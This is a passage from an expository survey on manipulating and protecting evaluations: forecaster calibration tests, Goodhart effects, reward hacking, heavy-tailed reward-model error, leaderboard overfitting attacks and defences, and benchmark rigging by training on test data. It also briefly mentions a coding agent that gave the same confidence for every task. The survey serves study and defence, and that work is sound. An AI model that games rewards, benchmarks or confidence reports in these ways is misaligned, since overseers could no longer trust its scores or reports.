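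An ignorant forecaster needs to know how the tester will judge him, because no strategy passes every prequential test. But keeping the choice of test secret may not stop him. Olszewski and Sandroni show that if he knows the odds with which she will draw each of several prequential tests, he can randomise his forecasts so that he will probably pass, whatever happens. In practice he may struggle to find the right strategy. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) points out that the general theorems prove that such strategies exist without showing how to construct them.

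### Asking for more, or assuming more

The tester can avoid these results by demanding the whole theory in advance, including what the forecaster would say after histories that never occur. Dekel and Feinberg found a test of this kind in 2006, but their proof relied on the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about infinite sets that can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics. Olszewski and Sandroni constructed such a test without that assumption.

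Their tester starts with an infinite list of sequences, such as all those with finitely many wet days. For each listed sequence, she marks every sequence that matches it up to some date. She picks the dates late enough that, under the forecaster's own theory, the marked sequences have a total probability below some tiny level. She repeats this with ever lower levels and fails him if the actual sequence is marked every time, so a true expert fails with probability zero. An ignorant forecaster can draw his theory at random, but some dates are late enough for nearly all the theories he might draw. A sequence that matches listed ones up to those dates will make him fail for nearly any theory he draws.

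This guarantees only that there are sequences on which he fails. These sequences form a topologically large set but may still be unlikely to occur. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that their test will probably catch an ignorant forecaster or confidently recommend using it. For any finite list of processes, he can make failure unlikely under every one. Olszewski and Sandroni also give a version of the test that can fail him after finitely many outcomes, but the tester cannot set a deadline for passing him, since the minimax argument would then apply again.

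A tester who knows something about the process has more options. Sandroni and Shmaya consider exchangeable processes, in which the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability, and require the forecaster's theory to be exchangeable too. Seasonal weather violates this assumption, so the test may fail a true expert. *Mostly Calibrated* (Feinberg and Lambert, 2011) makes no such assumption, but its test will fail true experts under some processes. The set of these processes is small, though again only in the topological sense.

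Finally, the tester can rely on the forecaster's limited computing power. In 2007, Fortnow and Vohra described a prequential test that takes a great deal of computation to manipulate. Limited computing power does not protect the ordinary calibration test, because easy strategies for manipulating it already exist.

### Comparing forecasters

With two forecasters, the tester can ask which is better instead of whether either is right. One method is to multiply the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what happened and prefer the one with the larger product, which is equivalent to comparing their total logarithmic scores. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On comparison of expert*, describe Al-Najjar and Weinstein's result that, when one forecaster knows the process and the other is ignorant, either a test of this kind identifies the informed one or the ignorant one's forecasts are close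 to his. Kavaler and Smorodinsky's own test never picks another forecaster over one who knows the true process, but it is sometimes inconclusive.

The better of two forecasters may still be bad. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) gives an example in which it rains with probability 0.5 each day, one forecaster always says 60%, and the other always says 10%. After ten days, five of them rainy, the product of the probabilities the first forecaster gave to the observed weather is about 135 times the second's.

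Feinberg and Stewart proposed a different comparison, called cross-calibration, which checks how often it rains for each combination of the forecasters' predictions. Suppose an ignorant forecaster says 50% every day and an informed one says 90% or 10%. It rains on about 90% of the days when the informed forecaster says 90%, which shows that the ignorant forecaster's 50% is wrong on those days. If a true expert takes part, an ignorant forecaster has a chance of passing only under a topologically small set of processes.

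If none of the forecasters is an expert, comparing them may reveal nothing. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) cites a proof by Olszewski and Sandroni that two ignorant forecasters can independently pass a comparative test, even with unlimited data.

### Contracts that only an expert should accept

The tester could also try to deter ignorant forecasters from offering theories. Olszewski and Sandroni consider a contract that pays a forecaster a fee for his theory and imposes a penalty larger than the fee if the theory fails a test. A true expert accepts because he hardly ever fails. They assume that an ignorant forecaster judges the contract by its worst case. If he can manipulate the test, he is safe even in the worst case, so he accepts too. With their nonmanipulable test he declines, although a less pessimistic forecaster might accept.

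Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, explain why it is hard to separate experts from charlatans with a contract. For any charlatan, some expert might hold the same belief about the outcome, and both would expect the same payment. So if every expert would accept a contract, every charlatan would too. Whitmeyer and Zhang avoid this problem by defining an expert as someone who can learn more after signing.

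Suppose a medical treatment succeeds with probability either 3/4 or 1/4, and an expert can run a pilot study that points to the right figure with probability 3/4. The contract pays the forecaster 45 to name the less likely outcome and charges him 100 if that outcome occurs. An expert who relies on the pilot pays the penalty with probability 3/8, so he expects to earn 7.5 minus the cost of the study. A charlatan who thinks the two figures equally likely expects to pay the penalty with probability 1/2 and lose 5 on average, so he declines. However, a charlatan convinced that the treatment succeeds with probability 3/4 expects to gain 20, even if he is mistaken. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that any contract acceptable to every expert will fail to deter charlatans who hold certain beliefs.

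Barreras and Riascos instead pay each forecaster his quadratic score minus a rival's, plus a small bonus. An informed forecaster who tells the truth always expects at least the bonus. Suppose an ignorant one thinks the probability of an event is either 0.2 or 0.8, and fears that his rival knows which. His safest report is 0.5, which scores on average 0.3² = 0.09 less than an informed rival's report. If the bonus is 0.05, he expects to lose 0.04 in the worst case, so he declines to take part.

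The contract needs only one event, but the bonus must be below 0.09 in this example. A mistake in an inequality in Barreras and Riascos's proof allows a bonus twice as large, which is large enough that an ignorant forecaster would accept the contract. They also acknowledge that if two ignorant forecasters submit identical reports, their scores cancel and both collect the bonus.

### What an informed forecaster can hide

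A forecaster who knows the process can also exploit a calibration test. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2026) study an expert trying to influence a decision-maker who trusts the expert's forecasts as long as they stay calibrated. They prove that if the process has a stable long-run pattern, the expert can blend the true probabilities but cannot sharpen them.

Suppose the chance of rain is 80% on half the days and 20% on the other half. The expert can announce 60% on two thirds of the 80% days and one third of the 20% days, and 40% on all the others. It will then rain on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast and 40% of the days with a 40% forecast. But the expert cannot replace 80% with 100%, because it would rain on only 80% of those days. The announced forecasts must form a mean-preserving contraction of the true probabilities, which means they have the same average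 but are less spread out. The coding agent that reported 0.92 for every task was likewise giving the same forecast to tasks with different probabilities.

Jain and Perchet apply the result to a financial platform that knows each day whether the chance of a good market is 95% or 5%. Vague forecasts keep users on the site longer, but precise ones improve its reputation. For some weightings of these two aims, the platform does best by announcing only 85% or 15%, and by choosing the wrong one of the two on one day in nine. Users then sometimes see 85% when the true chance is 5%, yet the platform's record is perfectly calibrated. The model assumes that the platform loses more by failing the calibration test than it could gain by distorting its forecasts further. An ignorant platform could also stay calibrated, but it could not guarantee itself as high a payoff, partly because knowing the true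 chances makes more profitable distortions possible.

### Calibration is only part of accuracy

An obvious objection is that nobody should judge forecasters by calibration alone. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always says 0.5 is calibrated, and so is an informed one who correctly says 0.9 on half the days and 0.1 on the rest. But the first has a mean squared error of 0.25 and the second has one of 0.09. Mean squared error also reveals the platform's distortion, which raises it from 0.0475 to 0.1275.

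Foster and Hart make this objection precise by splitting the mean squared error, which they call the Brier score, into two parts. They group the days by forecast. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and its frequency of rain. The refinement part is the average variance of the weather within the groups, which is low if the forecaster has sorted similar days together. This sorting ability is often called resolution. If it rains every second day, a constant forecast of 50% has a calibration part of 0 and a refinement part of 0.25. A forecaster who says 75% on the wet days and 25% on the dry ones sorts the days perfectly, so her refinement part is 0, but her calibration part is 1/16. According to *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026), the logarithmic score splits in the same way.

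Foster and Vohra's theorem concerns only the calibration part. An ignorant forecaster can bring that part close to zero on any sequence, but he cannot guarantee a low mean squared error, nor can anyone else if the weather is unpredictable. The theorem is therefore consistent with the quadratic score being proper, since the score still penalises him for every gap between his report and the true probability, even if he randomises.

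A proper score still does not give the tester a way to pass or fail a single forecaster. If it rains with probability 0.5 each day, independently of the past, a true expert has an expected mean squared error of 0.25, so a tester who wants every expert to pass cannot set a stricter pass mark. But anyone who always forecasts 0.5 scores exactly 0.25 on every sequence, and passes. The tester could instead make the pass mark depend on the forecasts. If the true probability of rain is *q*, a forecast of *q* has an expected squared error of *q*(1 − *q*), so the tester could check whether the forecaster's average squared error is close to the average of *q*(1 − *q*) over the forecasts. The constant forecast of 0.5 also passes this test, because both averages are always 0.25.

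A tester can use proper scores to compare forecasters who predict the same events, but should collect their forecasts at the same time. Foster and Hart show that someone who sees another forecaster's prediction each morning can get a better score than she does without knowing anything about the weather. He replaces her forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when she announced the same figure. In the long run, his mean squared error is lower than hers by at least the calibration part of her error. If he did this with the forecaster who says 75% and 25%, he would soon be announcing 100% and 0% and would rank above her.

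## Theory: strong optimisation of an imperfect or reused score

When participants optimise a score hard, it can fail because it leaves out something the designer wants, because it contains random error, or because the designer lets participants try the same test items repeatedly. Each problem arises only under certain conditions, and sometimes hard optimisation does no harm beyond inflating scores. The theory therefore doesn't support the broader claim, which people sometimes take from Goodhart's law, that any score will fail if participants optimise it hard enough.

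### Effort moves to what the score measures

Around 1990, Americans were debating whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled when this fear would be justified. In their model, an employee divides her effort among several tasks, and her employer can measure only some of them. He pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. He sets the bonus knowing that she will choose the efforts that suit her best.

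Suppose a school can test basic skills but not higher-order thinking, and that teachers would teach some of both without a bonus. Let *B*₁ and *B*₂ be the value of a little more teaching of each, and let *d* be the amount of higher-order teaching that each extra unit of basic teaching displaces. If the teacher doesn't mind risk, the best bonus per unit of basic teaching is

*B*₁ − *d* × *B*₂.

If both kinds of teaching are worth 1 and *d* is 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5, half of what it would be if nothing were displaced. If higher-order teaching is worth 3, the formula gives −0.5, so the school should pay teachers less when test scores rise. But teachers could then lower the scores on purpose. If they lose nothing by doing so, the best workable bonus is zero, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

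Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which any bonus is harmful. A builder is willing to work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides them between speed and care. The customer can measure only speed, and a job done without care is worthless. The builder will divide his time as the customer asks if he gets only the fixed wage, but even a tiny bonus for speed makes him spend all his time on speed. He switches completely because he has no preference between the two tasks. If he took some pride in careful work, a small bonus would shift only some of his hours.

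According to Holmstrom and Milgrom, the economist George Baker reached a related conclusion at about the same time, that employers should offer weaker incentives than standard theory suggests when a measure leads employees to put effort in the wrong places. For example, suppose an employee can do real work, which adds 1 per unit to both her output and her score, or padding, which adds 1 per unit to her score alone. Each activity costs her half the square of the amount she does. With a bonus of *b* per point, she does *b* units of each. The real work is worth *b* and her total effort costs *b*², so she and her employer together gain *b* − *b*². This is highest when *b* is 0.5. A bonus of 1 would be ideal if padding were impossible, but here it reduces their gain to zero, and any higher bonus leaves them worse off than no bonus.

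Padding can be outright cheating. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography students the answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her performance rating.

One remedy is to give the easily measured tasks to one employee and the rest to another, and to offer a strong bonus only to the first. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite evidence that firms adjust incentives roughly as the model predicts. Electronics companies were more likely to use their own salespeople instead of independent agents when individual sales were hard to measure. This evidence is indirect because it concerns how firms organise their sales, not whether a bonus reduced anyone's total output.

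### How much an omission can cost

Economists have long regarded contracts that cover every eventuality as impossible in practice. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that reward functions, the formulas that score a learning program's behaviour, likewise cannot in practice cover everything that matters. Designers therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about.

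*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a program optimises an incomplete proxy without limit. In one example, the designers of a website that recommends content want to maximise the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because attention is scarce, the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The program maximises only revenue plus engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

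Suppose the site starts with 3 units each of revenue and engagement and 6.4 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 18.8. At first the program's changes raise the total, because the site has too little revenue and engagement. The total peaks at 20, when all four amounts are 5, and then falls. If no amount can go below zero, it ends at 14.1, with no diversity or well-being left. Someone who watched only the early stages would conclude that the proxy worked well.

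Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever the designer leaves any attribute out of the proxy, the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem assumes that the program keeps optimising until the proxy reaches its maximum, and that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. The second assumption usually holds when returns diminish, so that each further unit of revenue adds less value for the resources it uses.

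Without diminishing returns, an incomplete proxy can be harmless. Suppose that a unit of revenue is always worth 1, a unit of well-being is always worth 0.5, and each takes the same resources to produce. A program that maximises revenue alone then raises total value by 0.5 with every unit it shifts from well-being to revenue, however many it has already shifted.

The designer can prevent the loss by making the program leave the omitted attributes unchanged, or by revising the proxy as conditions change. On the website, she could reward revenue and engagement only until they reached 5. Revising the proxy works only if she knows which attributes matter most at each point and the program changes things slowly enough for her to react. The program must also not waste resources, because if it might greatly reduce well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, she can rule out a loss only by switching it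 off at once.

### Proxies that nobody can hack

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. The paper gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner.

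If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic gets a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms. If it gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Any improvement in the proxy then adds at least 1 to the true reward, and neglecting the kitchen can subtract at most 1.

This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic gets a proxy reward of 1 and is worth 1 to its owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten, gets a proxy reward of 0.9 but is worth 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the robot can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true reward does, or if one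 of the two rewards treats all behaviour as equally good. The result still holds when only behaviour close to the highest possible proxy reward is considered. But if the robot must choose from a finite list of behaviours that don't all do the same thing, there is always an unhackable proxy that neither treats them all as equally good nor copies the true ranking.

The theorem is less alarming than it may sound, because a single pair of behaviours in the wrong order makes a proxy hackable, even if the loss is tiny and no learning program is likely to find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It also counts excellent behaviour that gets a low proxy reward, which is more a missed opportunity than a danger.

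### Picking the best of many noisy scores

A score that leaves nothing out can still mislead if it contains random error. Suppose a company tests *n* candidates and hires the one with the highest score. Each score is the candidate's quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Nobody games the test, and the company optimises only by testing more candidates.

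The scores have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a score of about 2.2. Because quality and error vary by the same amount, each accounts on average for half of a given score, so the winner's expected quality is 1.1. With 1,000 candidates, the winner scores about 4.6 and has an expected quality of 2.3.

The winner's score therefore overstates quality by more in the larger group (2.3 instead of 1.1), but the company still hires a better person by testing more people. If the errors were three times as spread out as quality, quality would account for a tenth of the winning score. The best of 1,000 would score about 10.3 and have an expected quality of 1.0, still well above average.

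This reassuring result depends on how the errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the error is always at least 1 and exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³. A candidate of average quality needs an error above 10 to score above 10, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,000. A candidate with a quality of 2 needs an error above 8, which is only about twice as likely. Candidates that good are rare, so most candidates who score above 10 are ordinary ones with a huge error. Under a standard bell curve, an error above 8 is about 80 million times as likely as an error above 10, so higher quality makes a candidate far more likely to score above 10.

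| Score above | Share of candidates who reach it | Their average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | About 1 in 36 | 1.1 |
| 10 | About 1 in 940 | 0.31 |
| 100 | About 1 in a million | 0.03 |

With this heavy-tailed error, selection at first picks out good candidates, but very strict selection is hardly better than choosing at random. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of candidates scoring above a threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, their average quality rises without limit.

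Kwa and colleagues apply this to the training of language models. Developers often train a language model to give answers that score highly with a reward model, a second model trained on human judgements. To stop the language model from exploiting errors in the scores, they also penalise it for departing from its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty may not help if the error is heavy-tailed. With the error described above, a model could answer as before 99.999% of the time and otherwise give one of the extremely rare answers whose error exceeds a million. Its average score would rise by about 15 and its divergence from the original model would be only about 0.0003, but its answers would be no better overall.

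The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that training would produce it. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Most sets of sampled scores were roughly bell-shaped, though one was ambiguous, and a search for text with unusually high scores found only small gains. They could not search all possible text, so they could not rule out heavy tails.

Light-tailed errors do not guarantee safety if they depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows the standard normal distribution and only candidates with a quality between −1 and 1 have any error, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Almost everyone with a very high score then comes from this group. As the threshold rises, the average quality above it levels off at 1, not at 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because candidates with a quality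 near 1 need the smallest error to pass. If only candidates with a quality between −2 and −1 had these errors, the average would tend to −1, and the top scorers would be worse than the average candidate. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this sort of dependence explains why other researchers have seen quality fall when they optimised reward models hard.

In that last case, score and quality are positively correlated among all candidates, but choosing the highest score is eventually worse than choosing at random. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), Laidlaw and co-authors reserve the term "reward hacking" for failures like this. They consider only proxies that are correlated with the true reward under some reference behaviour, and they call such a proxy hackable if the behaviour that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference behaviour.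 By this standard, choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates with bell-shaped, independent errors isn't hacking, even though half of the winner's score is luck.

### Learning the answers from the scores

So far each candidate has taken the test once. In machine-learning contests, participants can usually submit many times and see a score after each attempt. They predict labels for a set of items, such as whether each photograph is good or bad. The organiser keeps the correct labels secret so that the score reflects general ability, and a test set withheld in this way is called a holdout. But participants can learn a little about the labels from every score. Using this information to fit submissions to the particular test set is called adaptive overfitting.

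*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no skill. A participant submits random guesses, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by a majority vote on each item. She can do slightly better by also keeping the submissions that score below 50% and reversing their answers.

1. With *n* items that have two possible labels, the accuracy of a random submission has a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*). After the reversals, every submission is at or above 50%, by 0.4/√*n* on average.
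2. For any one item, *k* submissions therefore contain about 0.4*k*/√*n* more correct votes than half of *k*. The random variation in the number of correct votes is about √*k*/2.
3. The expected lead is 0.8√(*k*/*n*) times the size of this variation. By the bell curve, the majority is right with a probability of about 0.5 + 0.32√(*k*/*n*), as long as *k* is much smaller than *n*.

With 4,000 items and 400 submissions, the combined submission is about 60% accurate. If the participant discards the low-scoring submissions instead of reversing them, the multiplier is about 0.23 and the accuracy is 57%. Choosing the best of her 400 random submissions would give her only about 52%.

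She has learned nothing about photographs, so her accuracy on new items is still 50%. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 items that counted towards the public leaderboard and 8,000 that did not. The combined submission's accuracy was well above 50% on the first set and stayed close to 50% on the second. Kaggle already uses a separate set of items for its final ranking, which protects the prizes but not the public leaderboard.

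### Two ways to protect a test set

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, reveals a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by some margin. Otherwise it shows her the previous best again. Random submissions rarely beat the previous best by that margin, so she doesn't see most of their scores and can't tell which submissions to combine.

The proof relies on the Ladder giving participants little information. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so with a margin of 0.1 a participant can see only about ten improvements, however often she submits. There are therefore few possible sequences of feedback and few submissions that could result from them, so a large enough test set will give accurate scores for all of them at once. With *k* submissions, the gap between the best score shown and the true accuracy of the best submission is at most of the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). No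 method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of (log *k*/*n*)^(1/2). Because *k* appears only inside a logarithm, the possible error grows slowly with the number of submissions.

The guarantee is weak for small test sets. For 400 submissions and 4,000 items, Blum and Hardt's formula ensures only that the error is below about 0.21 with 95% confidence, even with the best choice of margin. The attack on an unprotected leaderboard produces an error only half that large. In their simulation, however, a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin kept the error small, even when they adapted the attack to it. They also used the Ladder to recalculate the leaderboard of a Kaggle contest with 1,785 valid submissions. The ranking hardly changed, but there had been little overfitting to prevent. They suggest that overfitting is sometimes mild because participants who use the leaderboard only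 to check whether their latest attempt is clearly better than their previous best are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves.

The Ladder's simplest version keeps a separate record for each participant, so a participant can get more information by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items sufficient for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt describe a version that keeps one record for each place on the leaderboard and doesn't depend on participants using a single account.

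*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a reusable holdout for analysts who have their own training data. An analyst submits a question, such as how accurate a particular model is, and an algorithm called Thresholdout computes the answer on both the training data and the holdout. If the two answers are close, it returns the training answer, which she could have calculated herself. If they differ by more than a threshold with random noise added, she has overfitted her training data, and the algorithm returns the holdout answer with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

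Because of the noise, no answer depends much on any single holdout item, a property called differential privacy, so the analyst cannot learn enough about individual items to fit them. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the truth until she uses up the budget. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of holdout items, as long as the number of questions that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of the number of items. In the random-guess attack, a guessing model is about 50% accurate on both sets, so the analyst would usually get back the training figure and learn nothing about the holdout.

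Other researchers have shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than *n*² questions if each may depend on the earlier answers. Both methods avoid this limit by answering less than participants might like. The Ladder gives an accurate score only for the best submission so far, and Thresholdout limits how often an analyst can overfit. Both keep a participant's score on the test items close to what she would get on all items of the same kind, but if the items leave out something the designer wants, she can still neglect it.

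### Proper scores on new outcomes

No amount of optimisation will overfit a strictly proper scoring rule applied to events that haven't happened yet. If a forecaster can only report, no report has a higher expected score than her true belief. To expect a higher score, she would have to learn more about the event, which is what the designer wants, or be able to do more than report.

The guarantee applies to the score she expects beforehand, so the most honest forecaster may not end up with the highest score. Suppose 100 independent events each have a probability of 0.5. A forecaster who always reports 0.5 gets an average quadratic score of 0.75. If 1,000 others choose between 0.4 and 0.6 at random for each event, each has an expected average of 0.74, but the luckiest will probably score about 0.77, beating her. On the next 100 events, the lucky forecaster's expected average is still 0.74.

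## Theory: AI benchmarks modelled as games

A benchmark's designer, the developers who compete on it and the AI systems that take it can all respond to one another. Researchers have begun to study these responses with game theory, which analyses what each player does given what the others do. The results depend heavily on which players the game includes and what they can do in it.

### Penalties for wrong answers

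Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or no answer. A system that assigns a 10% probability to an answer has an expected score of 0.1 if it gives that answer and 0 if it gives no answer, so guessing never lowers its score.

Kalai and co-authors proposed a remedy in 2025. The benchmark states a confidence threshold *t* and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error, while abstaining still scores 0. A system whose answer is right with probability *c* then expects

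*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is positive only when *c* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, an error costs 3 points. A system that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6 points by answering, and one that is 90% sure expects to gain 0.6. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a threshold of 0.25 deducts a third of a point per error, so a blind guess is worth nothing on average.

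This rule is proper but not strictly proper, because the system's choice reveals only whether its confidence is above the threshold. To learn the confidence itself, a designer could ask the system to state its confidence *r*, draw *t* uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and count the answer only if *r* is above *t*. If the system gains 1 − *t* for a counted answer that is right and loses *t* for one that is wrong, its expected score is *cr* − *r*²/2, which is highest when *r* = *c*. This is the quadratic rule in another form. It also avoids the problem that Pęski and Stewart described, because a system that deliberately gave a wrong answer and reported zero confidence in it would score zero.

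The result assumes that the system, or the process that trains it, maximises the expected score. A developer who cares only about first place may still want her system to guess. If it trails the leader by half a point with one question left, it should answer no matter how large the penalty for a wrong answer is.

### Weighting the items

A benchmark's overall score is usually a plain average, which gives every item the same weight. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) looks for better weights by adapting Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of an employee with several tasks. The designer publishes the weights, and a developer then decides how much effort to put into different kinds of training. The developer wants a high score but dislikes effort and risk. The designer wants to maximise the social value of the improvements minus the developer's costs.

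With a single item, four quantities matter: the social value *w* of a unit of performance, the item's improvability *x*, the variance *s* of the random noise in its score, and the developer's aversion to risk *r*. If the item has weight *v*, the developer raises performance by *xv*. The effort costs *xv*²/2 and the risk costs *rsv*²/2. The designer therefore maximises

*wxv* − *xv*²/2 − *rsv*²/2,

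and her best weight is *v* = *w* × *x*/(*x* + *rs*). If *w* and *rs* are both 1, an item with an improvability of 4 should have a weight of 0.8, and one with an improvability of 0.25 should have a weight of 0.2. When training for one item also improves others, a matrix version of the same formula gives the weights.

Difficulty alone is no reason to give an item less weight. If the score has no noise, or the developer doesn't mind risk, the best weight equals the item's social value, however hard the item is to improve. When the score is noisy, a risk-averse developer needs a larger expected reward to invest in an improvement that may not show up in it, and that extra reward is hardest to justify where the investment achieves little.

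The model assumes that society values performance on the items themselves. In the model, training on the test questions raises performance as surely as improving a system's general ability does. The weights can therefore direct effort towards valuable items, but they don't discourage gaming.

Haupt and colleagues roughly estimated the three item-level quantities for a standard collection of benchmark questions. They estimated social value from a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they wanted AI to do or help with, improvability from a family of open systems trained by different amounts, and noise from repeated training runs. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a system on example answers, was the most cost-effective way to improve half of the items. Reinforcement learning was best for a third, and pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, for 14%. A plain average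 would therefore steer developers towards fine-tuning. These figures come from systems with 4 billion parameters, and the pattern may differ in much larger ones. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that workers' preferences leave out consumers, students and safety, among other things.

### Developers competing for rank

When several developers compete, the value of one developer's improvement depends on what the others have done. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers who divide their investment among capabilities such as coding and mathematics. Each developer's payoff is its system's average chance of winning a head-to-head comparison, minus the cost of the investment.

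They show that a leaderboard that distinguishes sharply between systems can leave developers with no stable plan. Suppose two developers compete on one capability, and each unit of investment costs 0.1 and adds one unit of capability. A system with a lead of *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*τd*)), where a larger *τ* makes a small lead count for more. Let *τ* be 1.

1. If the two are level, a little more investment raises a developer's chance of winning by 0.25 per unit and costs only 0.1 per unit. Each therefore gains by pulling ahead.
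2. A developer that is behind gains more from each step as it approaches the leader. Stopping just short of the leader is never its best choice, so it should either overtake or invest nothing.
3. If it invests nothing, the leader does best by investing about 2.06 and winning 89% of comparisons. But the other developer could then invest 4.13 and win 89% itself, which would raise its payoff from 0.11 to 0.47.

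Raman and colleagues prove that the game in the example has no pure-strategy equilibrium whenever *τ* is more than four times the cost per unit. This means that, whatever the two developers invest, at least one would gain by changing its investment.

Diminishing returns can restore stability. If capability were instead the natural logarithm of 1 plus investment, both developers would invest 1.5 in this example and neither would gain by changing that amount. The general theorem guarantees an equilibrium when returns diminish quickly enough relative to how sharply the leaderboard separates systems.

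An unstable contest isn't necessarily bad for users, because in this model investment increases real capability. Competition also doesn't have to make all systems alike. Raman and colleagues give an example with two developers and two capabilities, in which each developer is four times as productive as its rival in one capability and invests only in that one. However, Raman and colleagues assume that developers care about their average win rate and not their rank, and note that this affects whether an equilibrium exists.

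Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) modelled investment in improvements specific to a benchmark. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) describes their model as one in which a designer first chooses how to run the evaluation, and competing developers then invest in such improvements. This is a Stackelberg game, meaning that one player commits before the others respond. Chen and co-authors ask whether the developers reach an equilibrium, and whether the ranking then reflects the systems' underlying capability.

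The designer's first move can affect whether developers prepare specially for a benchmark and whether the better system wins. Suppose system A would score 70 and system B 68 without special preparation, first place is worth 5 to a developer, and each extra point costs 1. If neither developer prepares, B's developer can win by spending slightly more than 2. A's developer then has a reason to respond, and the two keep outspending each other until one gives up. The winner no longer needs its preparation and would rather cut it, so the cycle starts again. But if the designer changes the test items so often that each extra point costs 3, B's developer would have to spend more than 6 to win a prize worth 5. Neither developer then prepares, and the better system wins.

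### Rigging a benchmark like an election

Many benchmarks combine scores from dozens of tasks, and a developer could cheat by training on the test data for some of them. Gordienko and colleagues model this as election fraud. The systems are the candidates, and each task is a voter who ranks them. Training on a task is like bribing one voter to move one candidate to the top of her list without reordering the others. Voting theorists already knew this problem as shift bribery.

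If each task is modelled as a voter and training on a task as a bribe, the number of voters the developer must bribe depends on how the leaderboard combines the tasks. Suppose a system scores 70 on each of ten tasks and the leader scores 80 on each. If training on a task raises the system's score there to 100, training on four tasks adds 120 points to its total, which is enough to overcome the leader's 100-point advantage. Now suppose the leaderboard uses the mean win rate, which is the share of competitors that a system beats on each task, averaged over tasks. If the system beats half the field on each task and the leader beats 95%, training on four tasks raises the system's mean win rate only from 50% to 70%, and it has to train on nine to overtake the leader. The mean win rate limits the benefit of a large gain on one task because a system can't do better than first place there.

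Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks each system on two real leaderboards would need to reach first place. The leaderboards are for MMLU, which has exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 reasoning tasks. The table gives the median number for each method of combining tasks. Under pairwise majority, a system comes first if it does at least as well as each rival on at least half of the tasks.

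| Method | MMLU (22 systems) | BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 of 57 (28%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

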